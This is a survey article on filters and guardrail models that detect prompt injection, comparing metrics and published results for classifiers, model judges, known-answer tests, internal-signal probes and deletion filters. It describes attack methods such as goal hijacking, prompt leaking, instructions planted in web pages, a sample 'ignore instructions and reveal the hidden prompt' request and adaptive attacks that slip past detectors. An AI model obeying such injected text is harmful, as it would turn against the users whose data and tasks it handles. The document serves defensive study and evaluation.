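# Guardrail models and input filters against prompt injection: published results and where they conflict

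## What prompt injection is and how a filter is scored

Prompt injection is text in a language model's input that makes the model depart from the instructions of its developer or user. It became a practical problem once companies built language models into products that process other people's writing, such as email assistants, search tools, coding agents and programs that sort job applications. Anyone who can get text into such a product's input can try to steer it. One common defense is a filter, a component that inspects text before the main model uses it and then passes, blocks or edits it. Many filters are themselves trained models, known as guardrail models. Published tests of these filters disagree widely, sometimes about the same released model, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a filter has to detect and what each published number measures.

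A summarizer is the simplest example of the problem. The developer writes an instruction asking for a short summary, and the program attaches the user's document and sends the model both as one string. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses the Declaration of Independence as the document. Given the plain text, the model summarizes it. If the document also contains a sentence that cancels the summary and asks for the single word "Injected", the model may reply with only that word. In that case the software has worked correctly, but the model has followed the wrong one of the two instructions in the string.

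Older kinds of software had a similar weakness, which engineers largely fixed. A database can keep a query separate from the data inside it, so that nothing a visitor types into a form runs as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, with no separate channel for commands. On this view, detecting injections, training models to give priority to real instructions and marking which parts are data are all attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. These methods can lower the risk, but David C doubts that any of them will remove it.

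Developers use special markers to label which parts of the input came from the developer, the user or an outside tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well these labels work. They wrapped identical web text in different labels and trained simple classifiers to recover the label from the model's internal activity. When they applied these classifiers to text whose style and label disagreed, the results followed the style, so text that sounded like a user's request registered inside the model as one, even when it was labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

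### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct injection, the attacker types into the application's own input field. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, first studied it systematically, using OpenAI's GPT-3. They distinguished two aims: goal hijacking, which makes the application print something the attacker chose, and prompt leaking, which makes it reveal the developer's hidden instructions. Across 35 application prompts, their best handwritten attempts hijacked the goal 58.6% of the time and leaked the prompt 23.6% of the time. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) still attributes direct injection to the user's message and the developer's instructions sharing one context window, the span of text that the model processes at once.

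In indirect injection, the attacker plants text in a web page, an email or a shared document and waits for someone else's assistant to retrieve it, so the attacker needs no access to the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. The person harmed is usually the user, who asked for something innocent. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) treats the prompt as trusted because it comes from the system's designer, and treats retrieved documents, tool results and web pages as untrusted. Greshake and colleagues also noticed that some systems of the time had input filters but did not apply them to retrieved material.

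A jailbreak, unlike a prompt injection, is a user's attempt to make a model produce content that its safety training forbids. The summarizer that prints "Injected" has broken no safety rule, and a user can get dangerous information out of a chatbot without subverting anyone's application. People confuse the two often enough that Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about the subject, published a post arguing that they are different. Some of the confusion arises because researchers use the terms in overlapping ways. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues applied "prompt injection" to attacks that get around content restrictions, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's text imitates a source with more authority.

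A filter's score depends on how the test defines injection. Jacob and colleagues treat every message a user sends directly to a chatbot as free of injection, arguing that users have little reason to attack themselves. They label any text without an injection harmless, even if it is objectionable in other ways. Flagging a jailbreak therefore counts as a false positive under their definition, but it would count as correct on a test set that classes jailbreaks as injection.

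### Where a filter sits and what follows a flag

A filter can inspect the user's message, the documents that a search step retrieves, or the results that tools return to an agent (a model that acts through software, such as by reading files or sending email). Only a filter on the user's message covers direct injection, but it does not inspect a poisoned web page that the system fetches later.

Who runs the filter also matters. Jacob and colleagues distinguish an application developer, who screens one product's traffic before sending it to the model, from a model provider, who screens everything that arrives. The provider has the harder job because its traffic includes enormous numbers of ordinary chat messages, nearly all harmless, and any of them could trigger a false alarm.

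When a filter flags text, the simplest response is to block it and return a refusal. In an agent, blocking can mean stopping the whole task. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a detector that scanned the output of every tool call and aborted the agent at the first flag. A less disruptive filter deletes the suspicious passage and forwards the rest. The least disruptive leaves the text in place and adds a warning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter of this last kind in the company's coding agent. It scans file contents, web pages and other tool results, and when something resembles an injection, it warns the agent to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request.

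The harm a filter's mistakes cause depends on what the system does when the filter flags an input. A false alarm that aborts the user's task is worse than one that adds a needless warning, which may do almost no harm. But if the system only warns the model about a real attack, the model still sees the attack and may follow it anyway. Two filters with identical error rates can therefore affect users very differently.

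### Scoring the filter by itself

A guardrail model typically gives each text a score, and its operator sets a threshold above which a text counts as an attack. Suppose a tester runs 100 attacks and 100 harmless texts through a filter with scores from 0 to 1, and the results (invented here for illustration) come out like this:

| Score | Attacks | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and above | 50 | 1 |
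| 0.5 to 0.9 | 30 | 9 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 15 | 30 |
| below 0.1 | 5 | 60 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the filter flags 80 attacks and 10 harmless texts. That gives four basic measures:

- The detection rate is the share of attacks that the filter flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. Many papers call it recall or the true positive rate.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of attacks that it misses, here 20%. It always equals one minus the detection rate.
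- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are attacks: 80 of 90, or 89%.

Unlike the other measures, precision depends on the ratio of attacks to harmless texts in the test set. The same filter would have far lower precision in real traffic, where attacks are rare.

Many studies compress the results into one number, F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate:

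F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

Here F1 comes to 0.84. The formula doesn't count the 90 harmless texts that the filter correctly let through, and a good F1 on one set of harmless texts guarantees little about another. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that scored above 0.98 on held-out test data. It then flagged roughly a third of a separate set of harmless prompts, selected from public collections because they touched on security and related subjects.

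All the figures so far depend on the threshold. At 0.9, the example filter catches 50% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless texts; at 0.1, it catches 95% and flags 40%. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. Google's machine-learning course defines it as the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example (here, an attack) above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table's 100 attacks and 100 harmless texts form 10,000 pairs. The attack falls in a higher band in 8,550 of them, and the two share a band in 1,070. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.91.

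Much of the example filter's AUC of 0.91 comes from thresholds that nobody would use. Jacob and colleagues doubt that any provider would accept a filter that blocks even 3% of harmless use, so they fix the FPR at 1% or lower and measure the detection rate there. For the example filter, that rate is 50%. The two scoring methods can also rank filters in opposite orders. On Jacob and colleagues' test data, the second version of a detector from the security company ProtectAI had a higher AUC than the first, 0.705 to 0.646, but at a 1% FPR it caught only 2.0% of attacks, while the first caught 7.1%.

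### Scoring the whole system

Unlike these measures, the attack success rate (ASR) shows whether attacks achieved anything. It is the share of attack attempts in which the whole system does what the attacker wanted. Its counterpart, utility, is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes.

Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo, a widely used test environment, to measure both whether an agent finishes the user's task and whether it carries out an attacker's. It gives the agent 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking accounts, and combines them with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. Code then checks the state of the accounts to determine both outcomes. The researchers measure utility with and without an attack. Under attack, a task counts only if the agent completes it without harmful side effects.

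An attack that gets past the filter doesn't always succeed. If the main model acts on one in ten of the 20 attacks that the example filter misses, 2 of the original 100 succeed, so the ASR is 2% although the FNR is 20%. With no filter, the same model would have an ASR of 10%. This calculation assumes that the attacks the filter misses are exactly as persuasive as the ones it catches, which may not be true. Shire and Kim explicitly distinguish between a missed attack and a successful one. In their benchmark, an attack "succeeds" when the detector passes it, and they make no claim about what a model would do next.

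Recent models often don't do what the attacker wants. Ye and colleagues had agents summarize a web page that hid a standard injection, 100 times per model. All but one model carried out the attacker's command in 0–2% of runs, and the exception did so in 26%. An attack can also fail because the model completes only part of it. One AgentDojo attack requires the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details. It never succeeded against GPT-4o, which often managed only one of the two.

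A low ASR can have causes other than a defense, including strict rules for counting success. *Render Before Reading* (2026) explains that AgentDojo's strict check requires the agent to complete the attacker's specified goal with the required details, so a half-finished attack counts as a failure. In the same study, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero under the default instructions, but the logs showed that the agent often put off financial actions whose details were unclear. The experimenters had to tell it that it had enough information to act before the test was a useful measure of resistance to injection.

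Measuring utility helps identify filters that stop attacks but also make a system useless. In *AutoDojo* (2026), prewritten attacks against the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded less than 10% of the time with no defense. Adding a guardrail model, PIGuard, reduced that to 0.0%, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed, with no attack present, from 89.5% to 54.4%. That would be a bad trade for most users, even though the filter looks perfect by ASR alone.

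Published results conflict even when testers set the main model aside and score only the filter. Meta's guardrail model Prompt Guard detects 71% of attacks at a 1% FPR in Meta's own evaluation. Jacob and colleagues measured 12.8% at the same FPR, counting only its injection flags and not its jailbreak flags. The second ProtectAI detector had an AUC of 0.705 in their test and 0.974 in Shire and Kim's. Neither the threshold nor the main model can explain that gap, because AUC does not depend on a threshold and no main model was involved. The two studies ran the same detector on different texts. Before relying on any single published score, the first thing to settle is why one filter can look excellent in one study and nearly useless in another.

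## How the filters reach a decision

Filters disagree partly because they look for different things. Some compare a text's wording with a list or with past attacks. Others have a language model judge the text, check whether the text distracts a model from a small task, or examine a model's internal activity while it processes the text. The same sentence can pass some checks and fail others, even when every filter works as designed. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the public page for the first version of the company's Prompt Guard filter, includes a good test case, a polite request that the assistant recommend one product over all others. This is an injection when it appears on a web page that someone else's assistant reads, but it doesn't mention earlier instructions or ask for anything dangerous.

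### Rules and keyword lists

The simplest filter searches incoming text for words, phrases or patterns that its author associates with attacks, and blocks the text if it finds one. Some versions give points for weaker signs and block the text when the total passes a set limit. These filters don't run a model, so a check takes almost no computation, and the operator can see exactly which pattern caused a block.

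A list covers only the wording its author anticipated. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) calls keyword filters "fundamentally reactive", because an attacker can reword an instruction and keep the same goal. The product request would pass most lists. An operator could add the word "recommend", but the filter would then block much of the retail web.

Lists also flag harmless text that contains a suspicious phrase. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) gives the example of a prompt about translating a historical novel for a class assignment, which ends by telling the model to let this prompt override all previous requests. A public test set labels the prompt a jailbreak, which Datta and Rajasekar consider the kind of mistake that keyword rules make. That is debatable, because Meta designed the second version of Prompt Guard to flag any explicit attempt to override earlier instructions,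 harmful or not. By that definition, flagging this prompt would be correct.

### Small trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns its patterns from labelled examples. The best-known ones are ProtectAI v2, Meta's Prompt Guard 1 and 2, and PIGuard. All of them are adapted from DeBERTa, a Microsoft family of encoders, which are language models that convert text into numbers instead of writing a reply. Jacob and colleagues' PromptShield is also a trained classifier.

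A classifier of this kind works in five steps:

1. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens.
2. The encoder computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, using the tokens on both sides of it.
3. The software reduces these vectors to one, either by averaging them or by taking the vector of a special marker at the start of the text.
4. A small final layer, the classification head, turns that vector into one raw score per label.
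5. A formula converts the raw scores into probabilities, and the software compares the attack probability with the threshold.

If the head gives a text raw scores of −1 for "harmless" and 2 for "attack", the attack probability is e² ÷ (e² + e⁻¹), or about 95%. That would exceed most thresholds.

Designers can vary the later steps. For example, Datta and Rajasekar tried giving some tokens more weight in step 3 and replacing the head with a random forest, a collection of decision trees. But the released filters mostly work the same way, so the examples and labels their developers chose account for much of the difference between them.

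Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a model with 184 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that classifies input as benign or injection. Its developers trained it on 22 public datasets, plus injections based on research papers, security competitions and user feedback. They say that it handles only English and does not detect jailbreaks. They also advise against running it on system prompts because it produces false alarms there, probably because system prompts consist largely of instructions to a model.

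Prompt Guard 1 has three labels: benign, injection and jailbreak. Meta's example of an injection asks the model to recommend one product over others. Its example of a jailbreak tells the model to ignore its instructions and reveal its hidden prompt, which Perez and Ribeiro would call prompt leaking, a form of prompt injection. A tester who counts only the injection label, as Jacob and colleagues did, may therefore record some correct detections as misses. This could explain part of the gap between their 12.8% detection rate and Meta's 71%.

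Meta dropped the injection label from Prompt Guard 2 because, according to its *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the label had proved too broad to be useful. The new model labels text as either benign or malicious, and text is malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. By that standard the product request is benign. Prompt Guard 2 can therefore miss a real injection and still be correct by Meta's definition, but the result counts as a miss on a test set that includes such requests.

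Meta also changed how the model learns. Standard training uses cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct label. The loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain, so the model can become extremely confident for accidental reasons, such as a topic that was common among the harmless training examples. Meta added a penalty based on "energy", which in its usual form is

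energy = −log(e^(benign score) + e^(malicious score))

A very high raw score for either label makes the energy strongly negative. Penalizing this on harmless prompts during training discourages the model from being overconfident about them. Meta reports that texts similar to known attacks now reliably get the highest scores, even among unfamiliar kinds of text. A modified tokenizer is meant to keep odd spacing and broken-up words from changing the result. The training data include attacks that testers used against earlier versions.

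Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes. The 86-million-parameter version uses a multilingual encoder, and Meta evaluated it in eight languages. The 22-million-parameter version is faster but weaker outside English because its encoder has no multilingual version.

*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced the filter now called PIGuard and released its training data and code, which makes it easier to study than filters whose training data are private. Mozilla.ai's documentation for InjecGuard lists PIGuard as the model's renamed successor, with the same DeBERTa design and additional training against over-defense, the flagging of harmless text that resembles an attack.

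These filters can read only a limited amount of text at once, and for both generations of Prompt Guard the limit is 512 tokens, roughly a page. ProtectAI's sample code cuts its input at the same length, so a developer who copies it will leave the rest of a long document unchecked. Meta recommends splitting long inputs and scanning the pieces in parallel. This covers the whole document, but each additional piece is another chance for a false alarm. A document of 10,000 tokens makes about 20 pieces. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, of harmless documents of that length. Newer encoders reduce the problem by reading more text at once, and Datta and Rajasekar built classifiers on encoders that accept up to 8,192 tokens.

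A longer window still does not tell the classifier what the user asked for or where the text came from. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the model takes a plain string with no particular prompt structure. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that the same instruction can be trustworthy in one place and malicious in another. A request to log in first is normal on a checkout page, and an instruction in a site's official interface is generally more reliable than one in a user's review. A filter that receives only the sentence has to score it the same way in both places.

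### Language models used as judges

A general-purpose language model can take more context into account. The operator gives it a question, the suspicious text and perhaps the user's request, and it returns a verdict. This requires a well-written prompt but no training.

Small models do this badly when asked a simple question. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, whether a text contained injected instructions. It flagged 89% to 100% of clean texts, depending on the task they came from. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) asked five open models of up to 9 billion parameters whether a text was safe to send to a chatbot. Their AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.75 on one test set and from 0.49 to 0.92 on another. So a published score for "an LLM judge" means little without the model's name and the wording of the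 question.

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a judge that checks an agent's actions before and after each tool call. Before the call, the judge receives the user's goal and the proposed call, and estimates its confidence that the call does not match the goal. If that confidence reaches the operator's threshold (0.7 in OpenAI's sample settings), the judge flags the call. After the tool has run, the judge compares the returned data with the goal in the same way. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the agent tries to look it up and also wire $1,000 to an unknown recipient. The judge flags the transfer because it has nothing to do with the weather. It would also flag a weather report that included the user's bank balance.

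This design doesn't depend on how an attacker words the injection, because the first check looks at the resulting action. It should work well against thefts and deletions unrelated to the user's request. It is less suited to attacks that change how the agent carries out the user's task, because OpenAI tells the judge to accept actions that are reasonable for the user's goal, even if they are not the best ones. If a shopper asks for advice and the agent recommends a product because a web page told it to, no tool call looks out of place.

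OpenAI tested the judge on 1,000 synthetic records of agents at work, half of them containing a misaligned action. With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, it detected 98.6% of the misaligned actions at a 1% FPR. The test was probably easier than real use, since in OpenAI's example an agent asked to schedule a meeting also requests the user's bank accounts. The smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, had an AUC of 0.943 but detected nothing at a 1% FPR. This is probably because it gave its highest confidence score to more than 1% of the harmless records, so any threshold low enough to flag a misaligned action would also push the FPR above 1%.

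The judge in *PromptSleuth* makes its comparison earlier. It identifies the task the application is supposed to perform and the tasks the incoming text asks for, then checks whether they are related in meaning. Wang and colleagues reason that attackers can vary their wording endlessly but always have to introduce an unauthorized task. They report that, on their own benchmark, the method misses far fewer attacks than earlier defenses but raises modestly more false alarms than the best of them.

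Any language model that reads the untrusted text to judge it may follow an instruction in that text, just as the main model might.

### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test turns this vulnerability into a means of detection. Hung and colleagues trace the idea to a 2022 post by Yohei Nakajima. The filter makes up a random key and tells a detection model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows. It then attaches the untrusted text. If the model's output contains the key, the filter passes the text. If the key is missing, the filter concludes that something in the text distracted the model, and flags it. In symbols, where g is the detection model, s is the instruction containing the key k, and x is the untrusted text:

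flag x if k does not appear in g(s + x)

A new key for each check prevents an attacker from including the answer in the text. The filter uses the detection model's output only for this test, so it does no harm if the model follows an injected instruction.

The known-answer test needs a model that attacks can easily distract. A model that resists injection well will repeat the key even when the text contains an attack, and the filter will pass the text. The test's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the model. On one test set, Hung and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.99 with Mistral-7B but only 0.27, far worse than chance, with Google's Gemma 2. On a second test set, no model scored above 0.70.

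Liu and colleagues deliberately trained a detection model to be more vulnerable. Their filter, DataSentinel, is a version of Mistral-7B that should lose the key whenever a text contains an injection and repeat it whenever the text is clean. If L is a loss that is small when the model outputs the key, the training minimizes

−(average L on attacked texts) + β × (average L on clean texts)

The first term rewards the detection model for failing to repeat the key on attacked texts, and the second rewards it for repeating the key on clean ones. The constant β sets the balance between the two. Training alternates between this step and a simulated attacker, which revises the attacked texts so that the detection model repeats the key while the main model still follows the injected instruction. Three rounds of training on 500 examples from a news summarization dataset took about three hours on one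 graphics processor, which cost around $0.90 to rent.

DataSentinel made almost no mistakes in Liu and colleagues' own tests, which used seven language tasks, such as spam detection, grammar correction and summarization, as both the user's task and the attacker's. Nine existing attack methods produced 35,700 attacked texts. DataSentinel missed at most 7% in any combination of tasks and attack, and usually none. It flagged no clean texts in six of the tasks and 1% in the seventh, although each task had only 100 clean texts. The unmodified known-answer test flagged 1–10% of the clean texts, and Mistral-7B, trained as an ordinary classifier on text from the same summarization dataset, flagged 10–98%. The dummy task seems to have helped the model apply what it learned to unfamiliar kinds of text, though 1,000 training examples is very few for an ordinary classifier.

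Liu and colleagues also tried three attacks designed with knowledge of the filter. DataSentinel still missed no more than 6% of the attacks in six of the seven tasks. The exception was sentiment analysis, deciding whether a text is positive or negative. When the attacker's task was also sentiment analysis, DataSentinel missed 87% of the attacks. In that case the attacker can change the answer by altering the data, without adding an instruction that would distract the detection model.

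Most of these texts were short. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DataSentinel flagged every clean text in two collections of long documents. Three of DataSentinel's five creators worked on that study, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the result. A missing key shows only that the model failed the dummy task, which can happen without an attack.

The operator also has less control than with a classifier. The test gives a yes-or-no answer with no threshold to adjust, so the operator can change the balance between missed attacks and false alarms only by retraining the model.

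### Signals inside the model

Other detectors examine the numbers a model computes while reading, rather than the text it writes. Injections leave traces in these numbers, which the detector uses to decide whether to flag a text. Ye and colleagues used such traces to measure how far a model confused a web page with its user.

Attention Tracker relies on attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different tokens. Each layer contains many attention heads, and for every token, each head distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones. Hung and colleagues looked at the last token of the input, which has the most direct influence on the reply. Certain heads put much of their weight on the developer's instruction when the data was clean, but that weight moved to the injected instruction when there was one.

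Only a few heads show this clearly. To find them, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made a second copy of each with a basic injection added. For every head they recorded the total weight on the instruction. They kept a head if

mean on clean texts − 4 × SD on clean texts > mean on attacked texts + 4 × SD on attacked texts

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, about 0.3% of heads passed. The focus score is the average weight that these heads give to the instruction, and the filter flags a text when the score falls below a threshold. The selection matters: on one test set, the AUC was 0.986 with the chosen heads and 0.821 with all of them.

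Hung and colleagues tested Attention Tracker on five open models. Its AUC was 0.99 or 1.00 on 2,000 queries they built from the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark, and 0.97 to 0.99 on a public dataset from the company deepset. These scores are excellent for a detector set up with only 30 sentences and their altered copies. But they don't show that one threshold would work everywhere, because Hung and colleagues averaged the AUC over different combinations of tasks. If clean texts score above attacked ones within every combination, the average is perfect, even if each combination needs its own threshold. Zou and colleagues found no threshold for Attention Tracker that kept both false alarms and missed attacks low across four collections of short texts. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) replaces the single threshold with a small trained classifier.

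Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, measure what they call task drift, a change in what the model takes its task to be. Their detector, TaskTracker, runs the model on the user's request alone and saves the activations (the numbers that a layer produces) at the last token. It then runs the model on the request together with the outside text, saves the activations again, and subtracts:

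drift = activations with the outside text − activations without it

A logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum, predicts whether the difference suggests a new instruction. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained it on Wikipedia paragraphs with ordinary tasks and questions inserted, and deliberately included no attacks. They then tested it on malicious requests, jailbreaks and coding tasks that were not in the training data. For each of six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, a classifier on the best layer had an AUC of at least 0.99.

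One experiment in the study shows that the detector responds to more than a change of topic. Abdelnabi and colleagues put the same questions into paragraphs either as instructions to the model or as a natural part of the prose. Classifiers on the later layers of Microsoft's Phi-3 separated the two with an AUC of about 0.99, while those on the earliest layers did little better than chance. The later layers apparently encode whether a sentence is addressed to the model.

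The AUC fell to 0.934 on a harder private collection of about 13,000 texts, which included long documents, several languages, code and subtly worded injections. Retraining on similar data raised the AUC to 0.989. The 0.934 figure is probably a better guide for an operator whose documents differ from the training data.

TaskTracker measures the model's internal response to its input, which does not always match what the model then does. Abdelnabi and colleagues found similar drift whether or not the model went on to carry out the injected task. The detector can therefore flag attacks that would have failed anyway. These count towards its detection rate, but stopping them does not lower the attack success rate.

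PIShield classifies the untrusted text without comparing it with the user's request. It feeds the text to an open model, takes the vector at the last token from one middle or late layer, and passes it to a logistic regression. Zou and colleagues chose this design because the vectors of a model trained to follow instructions should differ when a text contains instructions. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B without that training, no layer gave good results. They trained the classifier on 10,000 clean texts, some as long as 10,000 words, and 10,000 texts with instructions inserted.

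On average, PIShield flagged 0.5% of clean texts across six collections and missed 1.4% of attacks across eight. It also did well on the long documents on which DataSentinel failed. In another test, an attacker with full knowledge of the filter ran an automated search for injections that would get past it, and PIShield missed at most 2% of the results. Zou and colleagues suggest that changes that make an injection more effective also make it easier to detect. The search may instead have been too weak, since it ran for only 100 steps.

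Zou and colleagues made six of the eight attack collections themselves by inserting instructions into clean texts, much as they had made the training data. PIShield still performed strongly on the two collections from other researchers, missing 6% and 2% of the attacks. The clean collections are a more serious limitation because they contained reading passages and similar data with few legitimate instructions. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may flag harmless instructions. It would probably catch the product request, but it might also flag the request to log in first, and the web pages, manuals and emails that agents work with contain many sentences like that.

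### Filters that delete the suspicious passage

A filter that deletes an injection has to find the dangerous passage, because a flag on the whole document doesn't show where it is.

PromptArmor prompts a language model to judge whether the untrusted text contains injected instructions and, if so, to identify the passages. Software then deletes those passages and forwards the rest. Li and colleagues note that removing the passages preserves more of an agent's usefulness than blocking does. DataFilter uses a model trained to output a copy of the untrusted data without the injected instructions. The model also receives the trusted prompt, so it can take the user's task into account when deciding what to remove.

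PromptLocate searches for the injected instructions in a text that another detector has already flagged, so it can't help with an attack that the other detector missed. Zou and colleagues group it with tools for investigating an attack afterwards, though an operator could also use its output to clean the text.

Deletion makes some mistakes less serious. If the filter wrongly removes one harmless sentence from a long report, the user may never notice, whereas blocking the report would make all of it unavailable. But the filter can also remove the one sentence the user needed, or leave enough of an injection behind for the main model to follow. The usual error rates don't measure these partial failures, because they reflect only whether the filter flagged the text. To check whether the cleaning worked, a tester has to run the main model on the remaining text and measure attack success and utility.

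### Cost, delay and access to the main model

Zou and colleagues timed nine filters under the same conditions. The table shows the average time each filter took per text, beside the times that developers published for their own filters.

| Kind of filter | Zou and colleagues' timing | Developer's own timing | Access to the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | not timed | none | none |
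| Small classifiers | 0.012–0.014 s | 0.019–0.092 s (Prompt Guard 2) | none |
| Language model as judge | not timed | 1.2–5.9 s (OpenAI) | none |
| Known-answer test | 0.75 s (DataSentinel) | 0.7–1.6 s (DataSentinel) | none during use |
| Internal signals | 0.033 s (PIShield), 0.038 s (Attention Tracker), 0.52 s (TaskTracker) | almost none if the main model is already running (Attention Tracker) | internal values of the main model or a substitute |
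| Deletion | 1.04 s (PromptArmor) | none | none |

The ranking is more informative than the absolute times, which depend on hardware and text length. Meta's 0.092 seconds is for a full 512 tokens. A language model takes much longer to write an answer than to read a text, because it produces the answer one token at a time. That is why PIShield, which reads the text once with a model of 8 billion parameters, is over 20 times faster than DataSentinel, which has to wait for a model of similar size to write out the key.

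A filter's delay matters more when the filter runs often. In Liu and colleagues' setup, the main model took 15.3 seconds per task, so a single 1.6-second check added only about 10%. Agents need more checks, and the tasks Li and colleagues designed average about seven steps. If each step is one tool call, and OpenAI's judge runs before and after each call at the default model's median of 1.5 seconds each time, checking adds about 21 seconds to the task. A small classifier that scans each tool result once would add about a tenth of a second if the results are short.

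For anyone building on a closed model, access limits the choice of filter more than speed does. Classifiers, judges and deletion filters need only the text or a record of the agent's actions, so they work with any model. DataSentinel needs a main model during training, but not necessarily the one it will protect. When Liu and colleagues trained it with Llama 3, it missed at most 1% of attacks tuned to four other models.

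Attention Tracker and TaskTracker need internal values that companies selling access to closed models rarely share. A developer can run a smaller open model alongside the closed one and examine its internal values instead, as Zou and colleagues propose for PIShield. But models differ in which instructions they recognize, as Abdelnabi and colleagues point out, so the smaller model may show no reaction to instructions that the main model will follow.

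## Thresholds, false alarms and the rarity of attacks

Many studies report F1 at a default threshold, or AUC across all thresholds, rather than results at a threshold suited to real use. A filter can score well on both measures and still raise too many false alarms to be deployed.

### High scores from unusable filters

A filter that flags everything detects 100% of attacks, and its precision equals the share of attacks in the test set, p, so its F1 is 2p ÷ (1 + p). *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a developer's report on its own detector, combines 16 public benchmarks into a test set in which about 73% of the texts are attacks. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.844 on that set, but 0.002 in traffic with one attack per thousand texts.

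AUC averages the detection rate over every FPR from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% counts for only a hundredth of the total. A filter could detect no attacks at FPRs below 1%, detect every attack at higher FPRs, and still have an AUC of 0.99.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) tested several filters, including one that sends a text to a second classifier when the first one's result is uncertain. This filter had an AUC of 0.913 and a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless texts) of 0.846, but it caught no attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The test set had only 40 harmless texts, so the 1% limit allowed no false alarms, and a single harmless text with a top score could be enough to reduce the detection rate to zero. However, the filter also caught no attacks on another set with 384 harmless texts, where the limit allowed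 three false alarms.

### PromptShield

Jacob and colleagues, who fix the FPR first, use the name PromptShield for both a benchmark and the detectors they trained on it.

The benchmark contains conversational data and application data. Conversational data are messages that people type to a chatbot, all of which count as harmless under the researchers' definition. Application data combine a developer's prompt with outside input, and only these contain attacks. The researchers made many of the attacks by adding instructions to ordinary inputs in four known ways, and they took others that people wrote for HackAPrompt, a public hacking competition.

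Training and test data come from different sources:

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Chats and standalone requests | UltraChat, Alpaca, IFEval | LMSYS, Dolly |
| Harmless application inputs | Alpaca | Dolly, Natural Instructions, Python problems |
| Attacks | insertions into Alpaca, HackAPrompt | insertions into Dolly and the Python problems, Open-Prompt-Injection |

The phrases that introduce the inserted instructions also differ between the training and test sets, so a detector can't succeed by memorizing them. This makes the test harder than a random split of one collection would, but both sets use the same four insertion methods, which gives PromptShield's own detectors an advantage over filters trained on other data. The chats are also cleaner than real traffic because PromptShield removed toxic messages from LMSYS with a strict moderation filter, even though its definition treats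 them as harmless unless they contain an injection. A model provider would have to process those messages too, and might see more false alarms.

The main detector is an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, trained on 20,000 examples, about half of them attacks. On roughly 24,000 test examples, it had an AUC of 0.998 but missed more than half of the attacks at the strictest false positive rate (FPR). It found 94.8% of attacks at a 1% FPR, 87.8% at 0.5%, 65.3% at 0.1% and 47.5% at 0.05%.

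InjecGuard, the best filter from another developer, detected 20.4% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, and Prompt Guard 1 detected 12.8%. According to the paper's main text, the Prompt Guard result counts injection flags. But according to an appendix, the researchers used the jailbreak label instead, because Prompt Guard's developers had said it was closer to PromptShield's definition of injection.

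Jacob and colleagues repeated the training with five other base models:

| Base model | Parameters | AUC | Detection at 1% FPR | Detection at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-small | 61 million | 0.942 | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 184 million | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| FLAN-T5-base | 223 million | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 751 million | 0.985 | 55.6% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 0.960 | 67.3% | 30.8% |
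| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

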